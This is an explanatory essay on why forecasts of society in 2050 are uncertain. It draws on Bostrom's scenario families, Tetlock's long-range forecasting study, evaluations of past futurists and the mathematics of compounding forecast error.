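# Why predictions of society in 2050 are highly uncertain

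## What the claim about 2050 says

The claim is that predictions of society in 2050 are highly uncertain because by then humanity could be extinct, machines could have surpassed human intelligence, or the basic conditions of human life could have changed in some other way. Nobody can rule these outcomes out or count on any of them. The claim challenges an assumption behind most of the projections for 2050 that demographers, economists and climate scientists routinely publish. Each projection covers a few quantities, such as world population, and nearly all assume that a human society broadly like the present one will still exist. The claim dates from around 2007, when 2050 was about four decades away.

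It combines three statements, and they need different kinds of evidence.

One meaning of the claim is that long forecasts are unreliable. This is about forecasters, and the evidence for it is the record of old predictions. It could be true even if nothing dramatic happens before 2050.

Another part of the claim is that several radical outcomes are live possibilities, meaning that the probability of each is too high to ignore but well short of certainty. The record of old predictions cannot settle whether this is true, because it depends on facts about each outcome, such as what could kill everyone, how far and how fast machine intelligence can advance, and which parts of human biology people can learn to change.

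The last part of the claim is that expecting continuity is also a forecast. Continuity here means that politics, culture and devices will differ in 2050, but the human condition (lifespan, mental capacities, population, material wealth, the need to work) will be much as it is now. Many people plan as if this were true, though few argue for it. In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of the year before, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) listed this expectation among the habits that let people act without knowing what is coming. People treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience would justify, and they largely ignore changes whose character they cannot foresee.

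Long-range forecasts are unreliable, which is equally a reason to doubt anyone who is confident that upheaval will come or that it won't. "Much like today" is also a prediction about 2050, so a person who distrusts all such predictions cannot treat it as the neutral answer.

The claim also doesn't imply that people should give up predicting. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz drew roughly that conclusion in a paper on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. They argued that preparing for the future takes knowledge, the ability to learn from experience, attention to the present and resilient institutions, and that accurate prediction is irrelevant. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, replied that each item on their list depends on prediction. Experience helps only if its lessons will still apply, and nobody can build a resilient institution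 without some idea of what it must withstand.

### Four families of long-run futures

The same essay, which Bostrom circulated as a draft in 2007, has a classification of humanity's possible futures that is still useful. He sorted them into four families of scenarios by the level of technological development that humanity reaches and keeps, though a higher level is not necessarily better.

In the extinction scenarios, humans die out and nothing that could count as a successor replaces them. Bostrom distinguished this from humans turning into another form of life, which is a transformation rather than an ending.

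In recurrent collapse, civilization breaks down worldwide, survivors rebuild it, and the cycle repeats forever. Every recorded collapse has been local, while other societies continued elsewhere. An endless global cycle would also need an unusual cause, strong enough to destroy every advanced civilization but too weak to drive humans extinct.

In one kind of plateau scenario, humanity stays close to its present level permanently. In the other, technology advances a good deal further, then levels off before the human condition changes fundamentally. Bostrom thought the first kind implausible, largely because it would break with long-established trends.

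The last family, posthumanity, covers any future in which at least one basic parameter of human life has changed radically, for example if life expectancy exceeded 500 years. Humanity could reach this condition by slow growth over a long time. It could also get there in a burst of very fast technological development, an idea called the singularity hypothesis.

Bostrom's four kinds of scenario have no specific dates. For extinction he had in mind a period of about a hundred thousand years, and he suggested that a few hundred or a few thousand years might be enough for all four kinds to play out. A prediction about 2050 therefore has to address timing as well as outcome. If humanity dies out in 2300, life in 2050 may still have been ordinary. A few decades are too short to reveal a repeating cycle of collapse, so by 2050 people could see at most a single collapse, perhaps with the start of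 a recovery. They also could not tell a plateau from a pause. A posthuman condition that arrives by gradual growth might be centuries off.

A world in 2050 much like today's is thus compatible with all four families, so someone who shows that the human condition is bound to change eventually has not yet shown anything about 2050. Bostrom made a related point about the singularity hypothesis. Its supporters usually believe both that the change will be sudden and that it will come within a few decades, but evidence for one belief is not evidence for the other. He also asked whether people who doubt that radical technologies will ever arrive doubt that they are feasible or only that they will come soon. The difference is large over ten thousand years but hardly matters for a forecast about 2050, because a technology that arrives in 2080 will not exist in 2050 either.

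### Three meanings of "uncertain"

People who call 2050 uncertain may mean any of three things. They may mean that a single careful person would give noticeable probability to very different futures, that informed people disagree, or that there is no basis for assigning probabilities at all.

The range of outcomes a forecaster considers plausible is easy to confuse with disagreement between forecasters, and economists have measured the difference. *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, illustrates it with two forecasters whose best guesses are close together. They disagree equally little whether each is nearly sure of the guess or sees it as the middle of a very wide range, but they are much more uncertain in the second case.

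Most surveys collect only best guesses, which aren't enough to distinguish these situations. The European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters also asks each respondent to assign probabilities to a set of ranges, so it can be used to measure both disagreement among forecasters and their average uncertainty. Liberty Street Economics compared the two for forecasts of inflation one year ahead, from 1999 to 2013, and found a correlation of essentially zero. In the years after the financial crisis, disagreement returned to about its earlier level, while average uncertainty stayed nearly 50 percent higher than before. Inflation next year is a far narrower subject than society in 2050, and for other variables and horizons the correlation was mostly positive, though weak. Still, the result shows that experts can agree with one another even when each is very uncertain.

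*Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* treats total forecast uncertainty as the sum of the disagreement among forecasters and the variability they expect from future shocks that will affect all their forecasts. A count of opinions captures only the disagreement. The gap between disagreement and total uncertainty probably matters more at long range, because more shocks can occur. Even if every expert expected 2050 to resemble the present, one shock could make them all wrong.

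The idea that there may be no basis for probabilities is older. Keynes gave its best-known statement in 1937, when he wrote that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years later, the obsolescence of a new invention, or the position of private owners of wealth in the society of 1970. He did not count roulette as uncertain, because its odds are known, and he considered life expectancy only slightly uncertain and even the weather only moderately so. The year 1970 was then 33 years away, about ten years further than 2050 is from the end of 2026.

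Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, a review of Bostrom's later book on superintelligence, presents a modern version of this view. A superintelligence is a machine intellect far better than the best humans in practically every mental field. The reviewer argued that such a machine would have no precedent, and that without precedents or stable assumptions there is no basis for assigning a probability to any outcome.

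Bostrom had already rejected this position in his essay. He wrote that there is "a vast gulf" between knowing exactly what will happen and having no clue, and that humanity is somewhere in it. His standard for predictability is deliberately low. If a person can rule out even one scenario, or show that one way of assigning probabilities is less reasonable than another, the future is predictable to that degree.

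Keynes and Bostrom disagree less than they seem to. Keynes denied that anyone could calculate the probabilities as a casino or an insurer does, but he also observed that people who have to act behave as though they had the numbers. Bostrom claimed only that some degrees of belief about the future are easier to defend than others. This is much weaker than claiming to calculate the probabilities, and the roulette comparison doesn't refute it.

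### Credence, calibration, base rate and horizon

Four terms make it easier to say how much anyone knows about 2050.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. For example, a person who is 80 percent confident that a shop is still open has a credence of 0.8 that it is open. When exactly one of a set of possibilities must be true, the credences in them should add up to 1, so a person who raises their credence in one future has to lower it in at least one other.

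Calibration is the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. One dry day doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because calibration can only be judged over a long series of forecasts. That makes it hard to judge for predictions about 2050, since many of the forecasters will have retired by then and the year will come only once.

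A base rate is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. If a commuter's train was late on 12 of the last 60 mornings, the base rate for a late train tomorrow is 20 percent. The set of comparable cases, here the 60 mornings, is called the reference class, and choosing it takes judgement. If snow is falling, past snowy mornings may be a better class, though a smaller one. For an event that has never happened, people can disagree about which past cases are comparable at all.

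The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. A forecast made on Monday for a Saturday picnic has a horizon of five days, and one made on Thursday for the same picnic has a horizon of two days.

### Near, far and in between

Bostrom argued that predictions need not get worse as the horizon grows. In his example, it may be very hard to say where a traveller is one hour after she sets out, but easy after five hours, because by then she will have arrived. He added that the very distant future may be comparatively easy to predict because it is mostly a matter for cosmology.

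The year 2050 may be too far off to predict from existing prototypes and too near to predict from arguments about where things must eventually end up. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) observed that most technologies that will have a big impact in five or ten years are already in limited use, and that those that will reshape the world in less than fifteen years probably exist as laboratory prototypes. Counting from the end of 2026, fifteen years ends around 2041, so forecasters can't rely on today's prototypes for the last nine years before 2050. Broad statements become safer over longer periods. Bostrom argued that the longer the period, the less likely civilization is to stay within the present human condition throughout.

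In *What if we succeed*, a set of conference slides on artificial intelligence, Anders Sandberg judges that predictability is good within an era and "lousy" between eras. On that view, the difficulty of predicting 2050 depends on whether a change of era comes first, which people do not know in advance. If none does, 2050 is an ordinary medium-range forecast and the hard middle falls at some other time. Unlike the traveller, humanity has no timetable and may have several possible destinations, so that comparison is also imperfect.

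The forecast horizon for 2050 has shrunk. In *The World in 2050*, Bostrom (2000) imagined a broadcast from August 2050, half a century ahead, and warned readers not to put much weight on the timeline because the year was an outside constraint. The horizon was 43 years when he circulated his draft on the four families, and it is just over 23 years in December 2026.

As 2050 gets closer, a radical event before then becomes less likely, unless the yearly risk rises enough to offset the shorter time. Suppose, for illustration, that an event has a 1 percent chance of happening in each year in which it has not happened yet. The chance that it happens within 43 years is 1 − 0.99⁴³, or about 35 percent. Within 23 years, it is 1 − 0.99²³, or about 21 percent. But if the yearly chance has doubled to 2 percent by the time 23 years remain, the chance over those years is about 37 percent, slightly higher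 than the original 35 percent.

The year 2050 is now about two decades away, which gives another reason for suspicion that hardly applied in 2007. Bostrom remarked that two decades is "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change". It is close enough to hold people's attention and far enough away for a string of breakthroughs to seem possible. It is also about as long as a typical forecaster's remaining career, which limits the embarrassment of being wrong.

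## How forecasts made decades ahead have turned out

Few forecasts about society look decades ahead and have been clearly scored. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some in 1988 and 1997, when he asked people to forecast up to 25 years ahead, and he could not finish scoring them until 2022. Since 2050 is about 23 years away, these forecasts are the closest test of how well people predict at that distance. Older predictions about technology and society are more numerous, but the forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and graders often have to guess what they meant.

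### A test over 25 years

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. These long-range forecasts were a small part of a larger project on political forecasting, which mostly looked one to five years ahead. Each group considered 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them states. They estimated how likely each was to declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as proof. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular countries would lose territory to a secessionist movement or have their borders changed by force or negotiation.

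Four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 group specialised in nuclear weapons or their spread. Nine of the 1997 group specialised in secession, civil war or border disputes. The researchers compared the specialists on each subject with everyone else in the sample, who were also highly educated.

The main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

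That mark is easy to beat when most of the events are unlikely. Someone who gave every candidate a zero chance of becoming a declared nuclear power would have scored 0.12 at 25 years. The researchers therefore also compared people's forecasts with a rule that always gives the base rate for the period being forecast. The rule has an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how many of the events would occur.

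| Subject and horizon | Share that occurred | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

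Forecasts about both borders and nuclear weapons became less accurate as the horizon lengthened. At 25 years, people were still more accurate than the base-rate rule, but only slightly on borders, where their error grew about two and a half times as fast per year as it did for nuclear weapons. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years, probably because individual errors partly cancel.

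Expertise improved only the forecasts about nuclear weapons. In forecasts 25 years ahead, specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't, compared with 52 and 13 percent for non-specialists. Across all horizons, 23 percent of the changes that specialists rated more likely than not didn't happen, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. Specialists did no better on borders. In forecasts 25 years ahead, they gave the changes that happened an average probability of 37 percent, slightly less than the non-specialists' 41 percent.

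Tetlock and colleagues think this may be because nuclear proliferation is better understood than border change. Building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, and a few questions about a state may help a lot in predicting whether it will build one: whether it has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is at stake, and whether alliances, aid, sanctions or military strikes could stop it. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. Political scientists have no equally firm account of why borders change. However, Tetlock and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the sample was small and hurried, so it remains a hypothesis.

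The researchers chose both subjects because they change slowly. A variable qualified if it changed in at least 5 percent but fewer than 25 percent of cases over 25 years. They wanted questions that were hard enough to reveal skill, but not as hopeless as naming the president of the United States 25 years ahead. The results therefore show that some long-range political forecasts can beat simple rules, but not how well people forecast in general. The researchers concede that a sceptic could attribute the success to "easy questions in a placid period of history".

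The choice of subject matters even more for 2050, because every question assumed that states with borders and armies would still exist throughout the period. Someone could be excellent at such questions and have no skill in judging whether the human condition will change. Even for borders, the researchers projected from the observed loss of accuracy that shortly after 50 years, forecasts would be no better than answering 50 percent every time. That projection assumes that the world does not become more volatile.

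### Why most old forecasts teach so little

Before the 25-year results came out, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had looked for a larger body of evidence. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he reviewed forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was hard to learn much from them. He gave seven reasons, most of which apply to nearly every old prediction people quote about the future of society.

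Many forecasts are too vague to check. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would come into use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Another from the same year was that a central data store with "wide access" would appear between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of internet users. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when the actual level was about 370.

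Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to grade, because the data may be missing. One forecast made in 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. Graders found two sources of figures for some years but none for 2000, so they had to estimate the number for that year.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so graders can't judge their calibration. Words such as "likely" are too vague for this, since people use them for very different probabilities.

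Old forecasts are also hard to grade because there is usually no baseline to compare them with. A forecaster can get a perfect record by predicting only what everyone already expects. To judge whether a correct forecast was impressive, a grader needs to know what ordinary educated people would have predicted at the time, or what a simple extension of the trend would have given. Tetlock's study is valuable largely because it includes such comparisons.

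Muehlhauser added that forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known long-range studies ever checked how the forecasts turned out. Almost none of the studies were experiments that could show which methods made forecasts more accurate. Today's forecasters may also have different training and face different questions than the forecasters whose records survive.

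Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study to avoid some of these problems. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) set out to check at least 400 old forecasts and test which methods, subjects and time frames were associated with accuracy. Muehlhauser found those results difficult to learn from too, partly for the same reasons.

The weak record of long-range forecasting is a reason to be unsure how reliable a forecast for 2050 is, but it doesn't prove that such forecasts are worthless. Defenders can list prescient predictions and opponents can list absurd ones, but without a fair sample, either list is weak evidence of how reliable long-range forecasts are.

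### "The Year 2000"

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had turned to studying the future, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the most respected works of professional futurism. The book covers much more than technology, but the easiest part to grade is its list of 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

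*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) had eight experienced technologists and futurists rate each forecast on a scale from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the authors were thinking), with 3 meaning "not yet". *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 percent met that standard.

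The best-rated items were cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four lowest-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, cheap and reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles, and the use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power.

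The panel's results differed sharply by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields: computers and communication, infrastructure and transportation, health, materials, defence, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct. No other field did better than about 50 percent.

The economist John Kay had noticed the same pattern in a version of the list that Kahn and Wiener published as an article. *The future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998) credited them with foreseeing automated management, instant credit and banking systems, fax machines and perhaps two-way pocket phones. They missed the personal computer, because they expected people to use terminals connected to a giant central machine.

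In transport they expected personal flying platforms, giant supersonic jets and travel between planets. Kay pointed out that passengers normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner in 1939 and could cross it by jet in six hours in 1969, but that little had changed between then and the late 1990s except the comfort of the seats. The pair also expected new sources of power for buildings and vehicles, undersea colonies, artificial moons to light cities, drugs to improve memory and programmed dreams.

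Albright argues that the computing forecasts succeeded because the underlying technology was already improving steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, and both trends continued. Forecasters should therefore look for sustained trends, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones will last. Transport had also progressed rapidly for decades by 1967, yet according to Kay, extending past progress in transport, materials and medicine led to predictions of far more change than occurred.

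Some of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts came true, but later than they predicted. In 1998, Kay listed effective appetite control and battery-powered road vehicles among the failures, but new weight-loss drugs and electric cars have since made both common.

Whether Kahn and Wiener were overconfident depends on how likely they thought their forecasts were. They wrote that for each item someone could make a responsible case for "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of these estimates. Muehlhauser rejected a milder reading, in which they gave most items a good chance of perhaps 65 to 90 percent each, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations at even odds, give or take a factor of five. That range covers probabilities from about 17 to 83 percent, so anything on the more likely list should have been above 83 percent. If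 so, they expected about 90 items to succeed, and about 45 did. Kahn and Wiener also said in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, although hundreds of its statements look like predictions.

The result depends on how a grader treats near misses. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, was puzzled by the low score and regraded the 100 items himself. He found that 49 percent had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25 percent had come close. Counting the near misses as correct would bring the total to about three-quarters.

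Historians of technology have found roughly the same hit rate, a little under half, for earlier periods. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Specific expertise made no difference to accuracy. Predictions that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which suggests that forecasting what people will invent is easier than forecasting the society that results.

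### "Global Trends 2025"

In November 2008, the US National Intelligence Council, which produces long-term analysis for American intelligence agencies, published *Global Trends 2025*, a report looking 17 years ahead. The council's analysts separated developments they considered relatively certain from those they treated as open, and added fictional scenarios to provoke thought. The year 2025 has now passed, and some of their statements are specific enough to check.

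| What the council wrote in 2008 | What happened by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| China will have the world's second-largest economy and be a leading military power | Correct; China's economy passed Japan's in 2010 |
| The United States will remain the most powerful country but be less dominant | Broadly correct, though the wording would fit many outcomes |
| The world will have about 1.2 billion more people | Close; growth was somewhat higher |
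| Korea is likely to be unified, at least as a loose confederation | Wrong; the two states remain separate and hostile |
| Few countries will be able to expand oil and gas output much, and production will concentrate in unstable regions | Largely wrong; shale drilling made the United States the largest producer of both |
| A new respiratory disease could cause a pandemic, probably starting somewhere such as China or Southeast Asia | It happened, with covid-19, but the council gave no probability |

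The successes are mostly extensions of trends that were strong in 2008. The forecast about oil and gas failed because an existing production method became much cheaper and spread quickly. It is hard to judge how much credit the pandemic warning deserves. The analysts described the kind of event that occurred and correctly named China as a likely starting place, but they listed it as one of many possibilities. A government that read the passage could not have told whether they thought the chance was 5 percent or 50 percent.

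Scenarios are harder still to grade, because a set of different futures can't be proved wrong the way a single prediction can. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of forecasting methods, found good evidence for human judgement and statistical prediction but little for "foresight", the practice of scanning for trends and working through scenarios. The reviewers think this is because the field has shown little interest in testing its own methods. They treat the lack of evidence as a reason for caution rather than as proof that the methods fail.

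Hines had tried to test his own forecasts for the same target year. In 1997 he helped write a book about how science and technology would reshape American and world society by 2025. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, Hines (2009) used the book to answer clients who asked about accuracy, and he later said that he and his colleagues had been about 67 percent accurate. However, he was grading his own team's predictions, 16 years before the target year.

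### Two verdicts on the futurists

Holden Karnofsky, a former co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, thinks people have become too pessimistic about this record. To test it, he asked a small firm, Arb Research, to grade the non-fiction predictions of three mid-century science fiction writers: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but whose fame did not depend on having been right. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and scored the predictions it found as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Karnofsky reported the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

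Of their unambiguous predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Asimov got 44 percent right, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. Arb also rated each prediction's difficulty by how surprising it would have been at the time. Asimov got 48 percent of the difficult ones right and Clarke 58 percent, while Heinlein got one of 17. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road.

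Karnofsky concludes that forecasters often get 40 to 50 percent of interesting predictions right and tend to present them with too much confidence. He considers the overconfidence a separate fault that later forecasters can correct by stating probabilities. Gavin Leech, who worked on the grading, was a little less positive, judging in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022) that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

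Dan Luu, a software engineer who writes about technology, reached a much harsher verdict. He checked the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to assess, and found that all of them had poor records. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Others, such as Alvin Toffler, were mostly too vague to score.

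Luu blames the futurists' methods. They applied one or two big ideas, usually exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, and rarely examined their past mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to human life expectancy every year. He assumed it was already adding almost half a year annually, but Luu gives the real figure as about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with much of the worldwide gain coming from poorer countries catching up. The better forecasters in Luu's comparison, including the early leaders of Microsoft, had deep knowledge of one field. But Luu picked them from memory because he remembered them as good, so they are weak evidence about which methods work.

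The two men disagree partly because they chose different people to grade. Professional futurists have to keep producing striking predictions for an audience, whereas Asimov and Clarke made theirs in passing and often predicted modest progress. The treatment of ambiguous predictions matters less. Counting Arb's as failures would lower Asimov to 35 percent, Clarke to 40 and Heinlein to 28, all still far above anyone on Luu's list.

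A forecaster's measured accuracy seems to depend heavily on how strictly the grader marks. Kurzweil is widely claimed to be 86 percent accurate. Luu's figure of 7 percent comes from checking the list of predictions cited by one source for that claim. Karnofsky cites two other projects that graded predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. His predictions about 2009 were true about as often as they were false, while false predictions about 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The sets of predictions overlap only partly, but even so, Kurzweil's real accuracy can't be inferred from a single published percentage.

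Karnofsky and Luu were also asking different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether a thoughtful person's ideas about the distant future are good enough to take seriously, and for that purpose being right half the time, or even a third of the time, is encouraging. He has a stake in the answer because he argues that advanced artificial intelligence could make this the most important century in history. Luu was trying to decide which of today's forecasts for the next 10 to 50 years to believe, and a reader who believed everything in a book that is right a third of the time would be badly misinformed. The two views are compatible, because a careful person's radical prediction about 2050 can be likely enough to take seriously and still probably be wrong.

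### Disasters that did not come

Predictions of catastrophe have a particularly bad reputation, largely because of two books. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that humanity had lost the battle to feed itself, and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines in that decade killed a few million people, mainly in poor countries suffering from war, flood or drought. World food production grew faster than population, as farmers planted high-yielding wheat and rice and used more fertiliser and irrigation.

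Ehrlich made a clear prediction with a date attached, and it was wrong. Such warnings are sometimes defended on the grounds that they prompted the action that prevented the disaster, but Ehrlich had said it was too late for action to help. Indian farmers were already growing the new wheat when his book appeared, so he wasn't overtaken by an unforeseeable invention either.

For *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which is often mentioned together with the previous book, Donella Meadows and three colleagues built a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and natural resources, and ran it forward to 2100. Their main conclusion was that if growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, by 2072, and a sudden decline in population and industrial capacity would probably follow. In the model's standard run, industrial output starts to fall in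 the early decades of the twenty-first century, and population falls later. They added that the exact timing had no significance because the model was so simplified. Bostrom's essay on the future of humanity dates the predicted collapse to the 1980s or 1990s, which is earlier than the book does and would make the forecast another plain failure.

The earlier date may come from a table in the book showing how long known reserves of various materials would last if consumption kept growing. In that table, oil would last about 20 years, or 50 if reserves turned out to be five times as large. Neither figure was a date for the collapse of society.

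The main warning in *The Limits to Growth* has not failed yet, and the period it covers includes 2050. This is partly a weakness, because a warning that spans a hundred years and assumes trends continue unchanged resembles the forecasts that Muehlhauser found hard to judge. Predictions of scarcity also depend on predictions of demand, which have often been too high. Berkeley Lab describes a 2002 review in which Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey found that many major studies since the 1960s had overestimated US energy use in 2000 because they gave too little weight to surprises.

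Ehrlich's failure is good evidence against arguments that growing demand and a nearly fixed supply will lead to disaster within ten years. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophes with other causes, such as nuclear war. It also does not show that people who dismiss disasters are better forecasters, even when their scores are better.

In 1997, as part of a 25-year study, Tetlock and colleagues asked experts how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat against a military or civilian target. Specialists on proliferation put the chance at 5 percent within 10 years and 11 percent within 25, on average, while the others said 13 and 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. But the researchers calculated that the specialists would have scored worse than everyone else if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. We can't tell from a single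 run of history which group estimated the risk better. The true chance may have been tiny, or it may have been 5 percent a year and the world was lucky.

For the longer period, the 50 years ending in 2047, the specialists gave an average chance of 29 percent that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, and the others gave 30 percent.

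## Why errors grow with distance

Forecasts usually get worse as the horizon lengthens, but how fast depends on the subject. In Tetlock's 25-year study, for example, error grew much faster in forecasts about borders than in forecasts about nuclear weapons. Accuracy declines mainly because small errors in a growth rate compound, random shocks accumulate, the process behind a trend can change, and people discover things that nobody could have described beforehand. Statisticians can use past data to estimate the size of the compounding errors and ordinary shocks. Changes of process and new discoveries are much harder to measure, and most of the radical possibilities for 2050 depend on them.

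### Small errors in a growth rate

If an economy grows at a rate g every year, then after T years it will be (1 + g)ᵀ times its original size. A small error in g therefore compounds every year. If a forecaster expects 4 percent growth and the true rate is 3 percent, her forecast of the economy's size will be 5 percent too high after five years and 52 percent too high after 43.

Bostrom wrote in a 2007 draft that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050. Sevenfold growth in 43 years requires about 4.6 percent a year, and a slightly lower rate would lead to much less total growth.

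| Annual growth from 2007 | Size of the world economy in 2050 (2007 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3 |
| 3% | 3.6 |
| 4% | 5.4 |
| 4.6% | 7 |

The figure of seven may contain a small error. Bostrom added that the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100, which implies roughly another sevenfold increase between 2050 and 2100, or growth of 4 percent a year. If he assumed 4 percent throughout, he applied 50 years of growth to the 43 years before 2050, and the factor should have been 5.4.

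The world economy has since grown more slowly than either rate. From 2007 to 2024 it grew by roughly 2.6 percent a year at market exchange rates, and by a little over 3 percent after adjusting for differences in local prices. In 2024 it was therefore about 1.6 or 1.7 times its 2007 size, whereas growth of 4.6 percent a year would have made it 2.2 times that size. To reach seven times its 2007 size by 2050, it would have to grow by between 5.5 and 6 percent a year for 26 years. It has never grown that fast for so long, though some people expect artificial intelligence to make it grow even faster. The slower growth doesn't refute Bostrom, because he said only what would happen if the trend continued.

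An error of about one percentage point is realistic even for specialists. In *Most long term growth forecasts by economics researchers biased upwards*, Morikawa (2020) compared ten-year forecasts that Japanese economists made in 2006 and 2007 with actual growth. The forecasts tended to be too high, even excluding the years of the global financial crisis, and specialists in macroeconomics or growth were also wrong. Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters around the world, describes a similar record in *The Growth Forecast Puzzle*. In 2010, forecasters expected the world economy to grow by 3.3 percent in 2020, but by 2018 they had cut their long-term forecast to 2.5 percent. A difference of 0.8 percentage points a year changes the projected size of the economy by 8 percent after ten years and by 36 percent after forty.

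Averaging many people's forecasts, which helped in Tetlock's study, does little to correct this kind of error, because shared optimism remains in the average.

### Shocks that accumulate

A forecaster who knew the average growth rate exactly would still be wrong, because each year also brings good or bad shocks, such as an unusually good harvest or a banking crisis. If these shocks are independent of one another and their effects last, the forecast error slowly builds up.

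Errors from independent shocks grow with the square root of time. Suppose someone tosses a coin repeatedly, taking a step forward for every head and a step back for every tail. Her typical distance from the start, measured by the standard deviation, is 10 steps after 100 tosses and 20 after 400. Four times as many tosses only double the distance because many of the steps cancel. In general, if each period brings an independent shock with standard deviation σ, the variances add up to Tσ² after T periods, so the standard deviation of the total is σ√T.

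If yearly shocks to an economy have a standard deviation of 2 percent, the typical error in its projected size is 2 percent after one year, 4 percent after four years and almost 10 percent after 23. A forecaster who assumes 4 percent growth when the true average is 3 percent will be 25 percent too high after 23 years. An error in the assumed growth rate therefore usually matters more than shocks over decades, though not over a few years.

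The square-root rule holds only if shocks are independent and permanent. When an economy recovers the output it lost, the spread grows more slowly and may stop growing. The world economy shrank by about 3 percent in 2020, during the covid-19 pandemic, and grew by about 6 percent the next year, so much of that shock was temporary. But many rich countries never returned to their earlier path after the 2008 financial crisis. If a shock also lowers growth for years afterwards, errors grow faster than the square root of time.

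### When the process changes

Shocks move an economy around its trend, but a structural break changes the process that produces the trend, so the old trend is no longer a guide. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) covers 113 countries and finds large changes in the growth of income per person from one period to another. India's growth sped up from the 1970s, while Mexico's slowed after a currency crisis in 1994. Even a perfect estimate of Mexico's trend in 1993 could have led to a badly wrong forecast for the next twenty years.

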